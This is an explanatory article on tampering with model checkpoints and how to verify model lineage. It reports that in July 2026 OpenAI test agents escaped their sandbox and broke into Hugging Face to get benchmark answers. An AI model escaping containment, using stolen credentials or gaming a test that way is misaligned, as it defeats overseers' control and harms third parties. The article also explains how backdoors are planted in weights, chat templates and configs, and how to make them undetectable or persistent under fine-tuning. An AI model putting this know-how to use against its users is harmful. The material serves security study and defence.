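# Checkpoint tampering during fine-tuning: backdoors, lost safety behaviour and the verification of model lineage

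## What a training checkpoint is and where it can be altered

A checkpoint is the saved state of a machine-learning model in training. Checkpoint tampering is an unauthorised change to a checkpoint between the moment a program produces it and the moment someone loads or releases it. Such a change can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen condition, the trigger, occurs. It can also remove safety behaviour that the developers trained into the model, such as declining to help with a dangerous request. Later training that starts from the altered checkpoint may carry the change forward. The subject involves both computer security, which has long dealt with altered files, and machine learning, because most of a checkpoint consists of billions of numbers whose individual meaning nobody can read.

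### Weights, fine-tuning and checkpoints

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine its behaviour. Training changes them in many small steps. *GoCkpt* (2025), a paper on saving checkpoints faster, divides each step into three parts. In the forward pass, training data runs through the network with the current weights. The backward pass computes the gradients, which measure how the model's error would respond to a small change in each weight. In the update, the optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into changes) adjusts the weights and its own running records. Both therefore differ from step to step, and a checkpoint saves them as they stand at one step.

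Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller or more specific dataset. It uses the same training loop but starts from the model's existing weights, which very often come from somebody else. When Google released a library for signing models in April 2025, it described the usual process, in which one team trains a large foundation model, a separate team fine-tunes it for an application, and the result goes into a product. The teams may belong to different companies, and they pass models to one another through hubs, which are online repositories such as Hugging Face and Kaggle.

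Developers save the state of long training runs because machines fail. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), which describes a large training cluster, reports that a run can last several months and that hardware failures in that time are unavoidable. The cluster's software typically saves a checkpoint every five minutes, so a crash usually loses no more than five minutes of work. At that rate, a sixty-day run would save its state more than 17,000 times. *LLMTailor* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts the overhead of saving at 12 per cent of total training time in large runs, and as much as 43 per cent in some cases. Developers accept this overhead because they would otherwise have to start again after a crash. The reload matters most for security, because whatever is on the disk at that point becomes the model.

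### What a checkpoint holds

Someone who only wants to use a model needs its weights and a few small files. Resuming training takes much more, mainly because of the optimizer. Large language models usually train with a member of the Adam family, which keeps two extra numbers for every weight: *m*, a running average of recent gradients, and *v*, a running average of their squares. Both enter the update:

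new weight = old weight − learning rate × *m* / (√*v* + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Modern training also does most of its arithmetic in 16-bit numbers, for speed, while the optimizer keeps a more exact 32-bit copy of the weights.

For a model with 7 billion weights, the 16-bit weights take about 14 GB, at two bytes each. The 32-bit copy and the two Adam records take 28 GB each, which brings the total to 98 GB. This matches Sun and colleagues' rule that a full checkpoint is at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model. Developers can't drop the optimizer state, which makes up most of the checkpoint, to save space. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) treats it as essential to a successful restart, and without it the resumed run can show large spikes or noisy updates.

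| Part of the checkpoint | Role | What a change could affect |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | The model that people run and release | Any behaviour, including backdoors and refusals |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | The version that the optimizer updates | The model that emerges from resumed training |
| Adam's two records | Direction and size of the next updates | The course of training just after a restart |
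| Random seeds | Shuffling of data and other chance elements | Whether a second run can reproduce the first |
| Data position | Place in the dataset at which to continue | Which examples the model sees twice or never |
| Configuration | Model structure, training step, learning rate | How the model runs, how fast it changes, which files load |
| Tokenizer | Splitting of text into units (tokens) | How the model receives particular words or strings |
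| Chat template | Arrangement of a conversation into one input text | Instructions that reach the model unseen by the user |

When a run resumes, the optimizer updates the 32-bit copy of the weights, and the program rounds the result to get the next 16-bit weights. If the program has restored the 32-bit copy from the checkpoint, a change made only to the 16-bit file disappears after one update, while a change to the 32-bit copy passes into the new 16-bit weights. Altered values of *m* or *v* would shift the weights in the steps after a restart even if both copies of the weights were intact, but the effect would fade as new gradients replaced the altered values. These points follow from the arithmetic and are not experimental results. They mean that checking only the released weights leaves most of a training checkpoint unexamined.

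A training run may resume from a checkpoint other than the one it saved without any visible sign of the change. To save storage, Sun and colleagues assembled checkpoints of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, taking the odd-numbered layers from one save and the even-numbered layers from the next, with the matching optimizer records. Fine-tuning resumed from the composite and finished with the same training loss (1.58) and evaluation loss (1.60) as the uninterrupted run. A normal loss curve is therefore poor evidence that a checkpoint is intact. The result is only weak evidence about malicious substitutions, because mixing layers from neighbouring saves of one untampered run is a mild change.

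The small files in a checkpoint can carry a backdoor even when the weights are unchanged. One example is the chat template, a short program bundled with the model that arranges the messages of a conversation into the format the model learned in training. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) left the developers' weights as released and added fewer than ten lines to such templates, so that a trigger phrase in the user's message inserted a hidden instruction. Across eighteen models, average factual accuracy on triggered questions fell from 90 per cent to 15 per cent, with no measurable loss on ordinary ones.

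An attacker can also alter configuration files. *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (2025) describes an entry that records where a model comes from and that loading software can use to fetch remote files. Editing this entry can redirect the user to a malicious model in another repository. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that a modified tokenizer can change how dangerous strings are split into tokens. The survey also covers adapters, small sets of extra weights that people load on top of a base model. A malicious adapter changes the model's behaviour without changing the base weights.

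### From download to release

Suppose a company downloads a 7-billion-parameter base model from a hub, fine-tunes it on its own customer correspondence, and publishes the result. Tampering can first occur in the hub's repository, where the base model's publisher, or anyone who has taken over the publisher's account, can replace files. Everyone who downloads the model after that gets the altered version. A file can also change in transit, for instance on a mirror or in a local cache. The company can detect such a change by comparing the file's digest, a short value computed from the file that changes if any bit changes, with the correct digest from a source it trusts.

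Next, the company's software loads the checkpoint. Some file formats can contain program code, which runs when the file is loaded, before anyone queries the model. Repositories can also contain code, separate from the weights, that the loading software runs.

File checks do not cover the weights while they are in memory during fine-tuning. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses Rowhammer to plant a backdoor at this stage. Rowhammer is a hardware fault in which rapid, repeated access to one row of memory cells flips bits in a neighbouring row. The paper also describes models that their makers have given a dormant backdoor, which a single flipped bit activates in deployment. If the flip happens during training, the next save records the altered weights as normal. A digest taken at that save will match the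 altered weights, so checking the file against it later will not reveal the change.

A checkpoint sits in storage between being saved and being reloaded, and anyone with write access to that storage can alter it. In large runs, each graphics processor writes its own slice of the optimizer state to a separate file, so a single checkpoint can consist of many files that all need guarding.

After training, somebody converts the model for use, often by quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Quantized models are often stored in GGUF, a format that packs weights, tokenizer and chat template into one file. Foundation-model developers typically release full-precision weights and leave quantization to volunteers. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face as of April 2026. Hugging Face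 also runs a tool that converts PyTorch models to its safetensors format. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) reports that anyone can run this tool on any public repository, whose owner then receives a proposal to add the converted file. Conversion makes verification harder because even an honest conversion changes the bytes, so the new file no longer matches the original's digest. Anyone who wants to check the file has to repeat the conversion or trust the person who did it.

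Harm can first appear during conversion. Developers sometimes transplant tokens from a donor model into a base model to give it a new vocabulary. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026) describes donors that pass the usual quality checks when tested alone but break the base model after the transplant. In one pair of models, an ordinary prompt produced a single attacker-chosen token repeated over all 256 positions of the output.

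The company then releases its model, and someone else uses it as a base model. A model's lineage consists of the parent models, data and training steps behind it. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) list what a useful training record would contain: identifiers and digests of the datasets, the training code and its version, the software environment, the optimizer settings and random seeds, the hardware type, and digests of the outputs. Few released models come with this much information, and Tan and colleagues describe existing records as often incomplete or unverifiable.

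### Poisoned data, altered weights and hidden code

Writers on model security often confuse three attacks that require different access and different defences. One is data poisoning, in which the attacker adds or changes training examples. In the classic demonstration on images, researchers stamped a small patch on a few training pictures and changed their labels to one they had chosen, and the model learned to give that label wherever the patch appeared. The training program worked as intended and the checkpoint is exactly what it produced, so an integrity check on the file correctly passes.

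An attacker can leave the training data alone and change the checkpoint's weights, either by calculating the changes directly or by doing some extra training of their own. Inspecting the dataset will not reveal this. The resulting backdoor may be the same as one caused by poisoned data, which is one reason people confuse weight tampering with data poisoning.

Hidden code affects the computer rather than the model's answers. The attacker puts program instructions in the file, and they run with the loading program's permissions. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, built a detector that watches for the effects, such as an unexpected network connection, while a model loads and runs. A backdoor in the weights need not cause any such event. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) likewise argues that safer file formats and code scanners address what happens at load time,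 while a conditional policy in the weights looks like any other capability until its trigger appears. This is right about formats and scanners, but experiments are needed to show whether analysis of the weights themselves can do better.

One attack can enable another. For example, code that runs when a checkpoint is loaded can rewrite the weights already in memory or the next checkpoint on disk. Modified chat templates fit none of the three descriptions well, because a template is a program but works by changing the text that an unaltered model receives.

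Researchers measure a backdoor mainly by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended. For an image classifier, Abbasi and colleagues write it as

attack success rate = Pr[ *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *t* ]

where *x* is a test image, *T*(*x*) the same image with the trigger added, *f* the model and *t* the attacker's target label. The figure needs a baseline. If a tenth of the test images already belong to class *t*, an honest and accurate classifier scores about 10 per cent on this formula. It also needs the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs beside it, because a backdoor that ruins normal performance soon attracts attention. Persistence is the survival of a planted change through later training on clean data. For a tampered base model this may matter more than the initial success rate, since the victim will probably fine-tune before using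 it.

Tampering does not require a trigger. Removing a model's refusals changes its behaviour for every user, and attack success rate as defined above does not apply.

### Pickle and safetensors

Python's standard module for saving objects is called pickle. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions that the loading program carries out to rebuild an object. Rebuilding may require importing a function and calling it, so the format allows both. The format does not limit these functions to harmless ones, so an attacker can name one that runs commands on the machine. The official documentation, Python's *pickle*, opens with the warning "The pickle module is not secure" and advises readers never to unpickle data that someone could have tampered with.

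PyTorch, the most widely used framework for training, builds on this module. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* describes an ordinary saved checkpoint as an archive with a pickle file for the structure and separate files for the raw numbers. Only the small pickle file can execute code. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default used a restricted loader that imports only the functions and classes needed for plain numerical data. *BC-Breaking Change*, mikaylagawarecki's announcement of the new default, cited the case of a ByteDance intern who had put exploits into model checkpoints. PyTorch acknowledges that the restricted loader does not stop denial-of-service attacks and may still allow memory corruption. Older checkpoints that contain whole program objects fail to load under the restriction, which users can switch off. PyTorch's reference page, *torch.load*, still carries the warning "Never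 load data from an untrusted source."

Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 to prevent model files from running code when they are loaded. A safetensors file begins with a number giving the length of its header. The header is written in JSON (a plain text format for data) and lists the name and type of each block of numbers, and the blocks themselves make up the rest of the file. The file cannot hold function calls or the structure of the model, so the loader has nothing to execute. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) gives a limit of 100 MB for the header and describes the format as the default for distributing models on its hub.

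Safetensors stores a model's weights but not its structure, which must come from separate code or configuration that brings its own risks. Formats that try to restore a complete model from data alone have proved less secure than their reputation suggests. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined frameworks that advertise secure loading of complete models and found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, each of which let a crafted file run arbitrary code. Some affected the "safe mode" of Keras, whose format describes models in JSON. The finding reveals no flaw in safetensors as a container for numbers, but it does show that a data format alone doesn't make the whole loading process safe. Safetensors also preserves tampered weights as exactly as unaltered ones.

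### Attackers and the access they need

To change a company's checkpoint, an outsider must either get write access, for example with stolen credentials for the company's storage or hub account, or intercept a download. Many will find it easier to publish their own model and wait for someone to use it.

An upstream publisher controls every file in a release and needs no access to the victim's systems. Ali and Case assume an attacker of this sort, who can also run the public scanners on a file before uploading it and keep revising until it passes. The template attack of Fogel and colleagues requires even less skill, since the attacker takes a reputable model, changes a few lines of its template and republishes it. A publisher who trains a backdoor into a model from the start has not, strictly, tampered with it, because the checkpoint is what its producer intended, but the downloader faces the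 same danger. An upstream publisher usually does not know what data the victim will use for fine-tuning, and so cannot be sure that the planted behaviour will last.

Insiders already have some of the access that outsiders have to steal. An engineer with write permission can alter a checkpoint between a save and a reload, and one who administers the training job may be able to reach the weights in memory. An insider may also control the logs or the key used to sign checkpoints. A signature is a cryptographic statement that someone vouches for a file, and an insider who controls the key can produce a valid one for an altered checkpoint.

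A service provider that fine-tunes, hosts or converts a model for a customer has authorised access to the weights. *FragToken* (2026) describes a hypothetical fine-tuning contractor who trains the model to split its answers into more and smaller tokens. The text reads much as before, but the customer pays for extra computation on every request, and the contractor needs no access after delivery. The customer would struggle to notice, because it expects fine-tuning to change the model's digest and has no untampered copy of the fine-tuned model for comparison.

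## Reported incidents and surveys of public model repositories

### The ByteDance case of 2024

In a widely reported case, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed on 19 October 2024 that an intern on its commercial technology team had maliciously interfered with model training tasks, and that it had dismissed him in August. According to the company's post, as reported by Rogelberg (2024) in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, the intern had no experience at ByteDance's AI Lab, and his actions had not affected the company's online business, commercial projects or large models.

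Anonymous posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern had injected code and altered parameters on a group of graphics processors, causing up to $10 million in damage. Lv, in *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, reports another rumour that the intern resented how the team allocated its resources and used malware from Hugging Face to add broken code to the model. ByteDance called the rumoured losses and a claim about 8,000 processors "seriously exaggerated", but gave no figure of its own.

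It is unclear whether the intern changed a checkpoint. Interfering with training tasks could mean anything from stopping jobs to altering saved weights, and the "parameters" in the posts could be weights or settings such as the learning rate. PyTorch's announcement of its restricted loader cites the case as an example of exploits in model checkpoints, but ByteDance did not confirm that the case involved such an exploit.

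ByteDance later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in a Beijing district court. Reuters reporters Mo and Goh cite the state-owned Legal Weekly, which drew on an internal ByteDance memo alleging code manipulation and unauthorised modifications. Their report dates from the filing, so it contains allegations, not court findings.

The confirmed facts show that someone in a junior position could disrupt training from inside. A ByteDance insider told Lv that the incident happened at the end of June, weeks before the dismissal, and an industry source blamed poor separation of permissions. The alleged harm was disrupted training and wasted computation, which the people running the jobs are likely to notice eventually. None of the reports alleges a backdoor.

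### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into its production systems, and on 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that its models had carried it out. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack to 9–13 July. OpenAI had been testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out through an unknown flaw in a software proxy. Hugging Face inferred that they broke into its systems to obtain the benchmark's solutions.

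Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the intrusion to a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploaded datasets. According to the company's fuller timeline of 27 July, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), one weakness let a crafted dataset read files on the server, including secrets and access tokens, and the other let text in a dataset's configuration run as program code.

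The agents then ran their own code on 41 production servers and gained full control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that a single stolen credential gave administrator rights across several internal clusters. A compromised GitHub application also gave the agents write access to the company's source code.

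In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are small applications that the hub hosts). It also said it had verified that its container images and published packages were clean. How reliable these statements are depends on what the company could check, and the published detail varies by asset.

| Asset | Access the agents had | What Hugging Face reported |
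|---|---|---|
| Source code | Write permission | No unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes |
| Container images and packages | Indirect, through the source code | Digests match the expected values |
| Dataset server's database | Read | No writes |
| Public models | 14 exposed credentials with write access | No models affected |

The digest comparison is good evidence for the images and packages if the expected values came from somewhere the agents could not write to. Getting similar evidence for public models would start with comparing today's files with a list of digests from before 9 July. Hugging Face would then have to establish who made each change, because a commit made with a stolen token looks like the owner's own. Neither the disclosure nor noze's summary of the timeline mentions such a comparison for models.

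Hugging Face later repeated its conclusion in firmer terms. On 16 July it had found no evidence of tampering and was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customer data. By 27 July it said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected with the benchmark, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected. But more opportunities for tampering had also come to light. The timeline revealed the write access to source code, which the first disclosure had not mentioned. OpenAI later reported that on 10 July an agent had reconstructed, validated and shared 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials with write access. These credentials were a more direct route to a public model than anything in the first disclosure.

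Some evidence about the agents' intent also makes tampering improbable in this case. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that whenever the agents made a destructive call to the cloud service, they used a setting that only simulates the action. Agents looking for test answers also had little reason to alter other people's models. This reasoning would not apply to an intrusion by someone who wanted to plant a backdoor. At the end of July noze still listed independent forensic confirmation as an open question, and *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* found no published results from the outside investigators by 16 August.

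### Malicious files on the hub

Malicious uploads that target downloaders are much better documented than tampering with existing models. In May 2026, a repository posing as an OpenAI release rose to the top of Hugging Face's trending list. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) reports that it reached 244,000 users. When run, the repository's loader script downloaded a data-stealing program from an outside server, so a scan of the repository's files would not have found that program. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer, a security company, reported it.

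Code can also run when the user has told the software not to allow it. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) describes three flaws in Diffusers, a popular library for image and video models. The library checked a repository for custom code in one request and downloaded the files in another, so it could still download and run code that the check had missed. Researchers at Zafran Labs discovered the flaws, and version 0.38.0 fixed them in May 2026. Attackers could have exploited these flaws, but that is weaker evidence of real harm than a malicious upload.

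In the widest search for malicious uploads, carried out in November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). Two came from an account called Mir2k, which had added a Windows remote-access trojan (a program that gives an attacker control of the computer) to the end of the GGUF file. Software that runs the model never reads that part of the file, so loading the model did not start the trojan. On 26 November the account also changed the chat template. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the model then began every reply with a command that would unpack and run the trojan. The other three models, from an account called timdedid, had templates that told coding agents to download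 and run a script whenever the user typed "What is".

In all five models, the attack was outside the weights, so removing the appended program and restoring a clean template would end it. Further training on clean data would not remove the program or the altered template if the developer copied them along with the model.

The "victims" in Düzgün's title are downloads, and downloading a model did not by itself infect anyone. Copies of the Mir2k models from before 26 November lacked the altered template, and with later copies a person or an agent still had to run the command. Hugging Face has since disabled the five models, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), but a copy remained on Ollama, another model distribution service.

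The uploaders advertised most of these models as "uncensored", and the name of one included "abliterated", a label for models modified to remove refusals. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on the hub with such labels in July 2026. Their publishers changed the safety behaviour openly, so this is not checkpoint tampering. The danger arises when someone fine-tunes one of these models and publishes the result without naming its parent.

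### Undocumented parents and old file formats

Hugging Face lets publishers name a model's parent (the model it was derived from) in a metadata field, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a measurement by Horwitz and colleagues, who found that over 60 per cent of models documented no parent. To build the Model Atlas, a map of Hugging Face's model family trees, they also had to inspect the largest groups of related models by hand to fill in missing entries.

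Some models have no parent because their developers trained them from scratch, and many publishers probably just left the field empty, so this figure does not measure how often publishers conceal a parent. It also counts a rarely used experiment the same as a popular model. For the remaining 40 per cent or less, publishers did state a parent, but they may be wrong. If researchers discovered a backdoor in a popular base model, they could not get a full list of the models built on it from the hub's metadata.

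Publishers have also given disputed or false accounts of where a model came from. Bin Adil and Aamir recall that in June 2024 other developers showed that Llama3-V was substantially a copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. In September 2024 Reflection-70B, a supposed breakthrough, lost its reputation after users compared weights and found that the claims about it did not hold up. In July 2025 an anonymous group argued from similarities in the weights that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which Huawei denied. These cases involved credit and honesty, with no suggestion of a backdoor. Each investigation depended on skilled volunteers, and in the Huawei dispute no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

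Casey and colleagues studied how older repositories moved from pickle-based files to safetensors. In August 2024 they listed 996,939 model repositories and selected 1,032 that predated the release of safetensors in September 2022, held a saved model and had changed during 2024. They then examined all 4,889 commits that touched a model file in these repositories. Only 418 commits added a safetensors file, and in 95.7 per cent of those the developer was accepting a proposal from Hugging Face's automatic conversion tool.

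Across 35,094 repositories, owners had accepted 13.9 per cent of the conversion tool's proposals and left 83.5 per cent open. Acceptance rose from 12.7 per cent in 2023 to 30.6 per cent in 2024. Some developers who discussed the proposals wanted to check the converted file first, and a few reported corrupted files, worse performance and, in one case, a converted file that behaved like the original model instead of the refined version. In February 2024 HiddenLayer showed how an attacker could hijack the conversion service, because it loaded the old pickle-based files to convert them.

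Converting a model to safetensors did little to remove the old risk, because 98.7 per cent of the repositories that had added safetensors kept their PyTorch files, and software that loaded those files could still run any code inside them. Keeping both formats also means keeping two copies of the weights that should be identical, and an attacker could alter just one. The sample excludes repositories first published after September 2022, so it shows how slowly older repositories changed and probably understates the use of safetensors across the hub.

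### The search for a backdoor used against real victims

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of a backdoor in a model's weights. A news search for attacks on real victims that used such a backdoor found only researchers' demonstrations and malware in files or templates. Among the demonstrations, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code.

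How much comfort to take from this depends on how likely anyone would be to find such a backdoor. Suppose that *k* models in public use contain one, and that each has the same independent chance *d* of being found, recognised for what it is and made public. Then

probability of no reports = (1 − *d*)^*k*

If there are 100 backdoored models and each has a 50 per cent chance of exposure (*d*), the probability that none is reported is less than one in 10^30. If *d* is 1 per cent, that probability is about 37 per cent, and the absence of reports would rule out only numbers of backdoored models above about 300, at the usual 95 per cent level. Nobody has measured *d*, and these values only illustrate how strongly the conclusion depends on it.

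Reported incidents probably understate how often tampering happens. A backdoor can stay inactive until the victim has adapted the model. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes an experimental backdoor of this type, and most of the models that contained it passed six published defences. A victim who sees a strange answer might attribute it to the ordinary unreliability of language models. Companies may also keep quiet about what they find. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 but confirmed the incident only in October, after the posts had spread. Düzgün's scan found appended programs and hostile templates, so the figure of five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories is not an estimate of how many contain backdoored weights.

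Even so, attackers' incentives suggest that there are few backdoored models. A program that steals passwords works as soon as someone runs it, and the fake OpenAI repository needed little more than a convincing name and a script. Someone who plants a backdoor in a base model has to wait until a worthwhile target adopts it, hope that the behaviour survives fine-tuning, and then find a way to send the trigger. For most criminals, the likely reward doesn't justify the effort. A patient attacker who wanted influence over one organisation might decide that it does, and would also have the strongest reasons to avoid being noticed.

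## Theory: when a backdoor can resist training and detection

An attacker who plants a backdoor in a base model needs it to escape detection and survive the victim's fine-tuning. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that each is possible under certain conditions. They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by changing a few digits in the application, such as the last digits of the amount. The bank can test the model on past applications, but these will almost never contain the digits that trigger the backdoor.

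A backdoor is undetectable, in their definition, if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from one that honest training produced. For a test *A* that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor, the difference

| Pr[*A*(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[*A*(honest model) = 1] |

must be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in *n*, a security setting such as the length of the key. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in *n*. Much depends on what the tester can see. With query access (also called black-box access), a tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs. With full access (white-box), the tester also has the architecture and every weight.

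### A backdoor behind a digital signature

In a digital signature scheme, the holder of the secret signing key can sign a message, and anyone with the public verification key can check the signature but cannot forge one. The attacker builds this check into the model, next to the original network. The modified model treats one part of every input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model returns the answer that the message specifies. Otherwise, as with practically every ordinary input, it returns the original network's answer. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker signs a message and writes the signature into a part of the input where small changes attract no attention.

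A simpler secret code would also be hard to hit by accident, since a random input passes a 256-bit checksum with probability 2^−256, or about one in 10^77. But anyone who found the checksum in the weights could work out how to satisfy it. Reading a signature check would not help them do this, because the verification key does not reveal the signing key. Finding a single input on which the backdoored and original models differ would amount to forging a signature, even for a tester who has the weights and has already seen many triggered inputs.

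The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert), as most of cryptography does. The backdoor is undetectable only to testers who can query the model but can't inspect its weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that the verification logic is easy to find in the weights. A tester who found it would know the model had a backdoor and could remove it without learning a working trigger. The paper also describes work by Draguns and colleagues, who compiled cryptographic functions into transformer language models. Nobody with limited computing power can elicit those backdoors, even with access to the weights, but the models are not fully undetectable.

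### Backdoors that the weights do not reveal

To hide a backdoor from a tester with full access, Goldwasser and colleagues used a much simpler type of network. It has one hidden layer of random features, which training leaves alone, and a trained output layer that adds them up with different weights. Each feature has the form

φ(*x*) = cos(2π(⟨*g*, *x*⟩ + *b*))

where *x* is the input, *g* a list of random numbers, *b* a random shift and ⟨*g*, *x*⟩ the sum of the products of their entries. An honest trainer draws *g* from the ordinary bell curve. The attacker draws it from a distribution that looks the same, except that for a secret vector *s* the product ⟨*g*, *s*⟩ is always very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, so φ(*x* + *s*) ≈ −φ(*x*). All the features change sign together, and so does the classifier's decision.

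Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers also relies on these problems. The attacker can run the prescribed training program on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers. A similar construction for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting that a cloud of random points is slightly stretched along one hidden direction involving few coordinates.

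This stronger guarantee comes with a weaker backdoor. Anyone who sees a triggered input beside its original can subtract one from the other to get *s*, then use it on any input. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the key gives its holder no real advantage in the cosine construction, because an efficient attacker can do better without it. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) reports that parts of the construction are harder to implement than the theory suggests.

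Later papers try to cover more realistic networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers any training method, provided that an honest trainer would also obfuscate the finished network, which means scrambling it so that nobody can read how it works. This obfuscation is far too slow for practical use. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start from trained image classifiers and hide a sparse change under random noise. They prove that the result is hard to distinguish from the original weights with similar noise added, but the proof does not cover comparison with the original weights themselves. Eggen and colleagues criticise the use of a noisy model for comparison because ordinary training does not produce such models. Their own attack on two standard image architectures avoids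 the added noise, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

Bogdanov and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be undetectable, up to a small error, even to a tester with unlimited computing power. The proof requires a first layer of frozen random numbers that compresses the input, whole-number inputs within a fixed range, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The attacker's key is a vector that barely changes the output when added to any input. The attacker could use it to make a forbidden input look like a permitted one, but not to choose an arbitrary answer.

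| Construction | Who cannot detect it | Main assumption | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) | Efficient testers with query access | One-way functions exist | Any classifier, with extra circuitry |
| Random cosine features (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) | Efficient testers with full access | Lattice problems are hard | One hidden layer |
| Random ReLU features (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) | Efficient testers with full access | Sparse PCA is hard | One hidden layer |
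| Sparse change under noise (Choudhary and colleagues) | Efficient testers with full access | Sparse PCA is hard; noisy weights count as clean | Trained image classifiers |
| Altered output layer (Eggen and colleagues) | Testers without a clean copy | Undetectability itself is conjectured | Trained image classifiers |
| Altered random first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Any tester with full access, up to a small error | None for hiding; lattice problems for exclusive use | Deep networks with a frozen first layer |

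None of the constructions in the table has a proof of full-access undetectability for an ordinary language model. The proofs also describe what happens as *n* grows, but don't establish how large a particular network must be for its backdoor to escape a particular tester.

### Why a zero gradient stops fine-tuning

A hidden backdoor could still disappear when the victim trains the model further. Goldwasser and colleagues call a network with weights *w* persistent for a loss ℓ, the error that training tries to reduce, if

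∇ℓ(*w*) = 0

so that the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is zero. Gradient descent replaces *w* by *w* − η∇ℓ(*w*), where η is the learning rate. With a zero gradient, the new weights equal the old ones, and every later step gives the same result. The paper proves that anyone can rebuild a network of depth *d* as one of depth *d* + 1 and proportional size that computes the same function and is persistent for every loss.

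The rebuilt network contains three copies of the original side by side, all reading the same input. A new output unit takes a majority vote, giving 1 if the copies' outputs add up to at least 1.5 and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the original is a single unit with weight 1 that outputs 1 when weight times input reaches 1.5. For the input 2, all three copies output 1, so the sum is 3 and the vote is 1. The victim now fine-tunes on data that give 0 as the correct answer for this input. Each entry of the gradient measures the effect of changing one weight while the others stay fixed. Lowering the weight in one copy from 1 to 0.5 makes that copy output 0, but the sum only falls to 2 and the vote is still 1. The error does not change, so the derivative is zero for that weight, and likewise for the weights in the other two copies. Changing the output unit's threshold slightly makes no difference either,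 because the outputs of three identical copies always add up to 0 or 3. Gradient descent therefore never corrects the answer, although lowering the weights in two copies together would.

The proof needs threshold units, which output exactly 0 or 1. A small change to a weight has no effect on a threshold unit's output unless the unit's input lies exactly on the threshold. A network of these units therefore has a zero gradient almost everywhere even without the three copies, which cover the exceptions. If the copies had smoothly varying outputs and the last unit averaged them, a small change to one weight would change the average and training would proceed. Transformers generally use smooth functions such as GELU, whose slope is almost never exactly zero.

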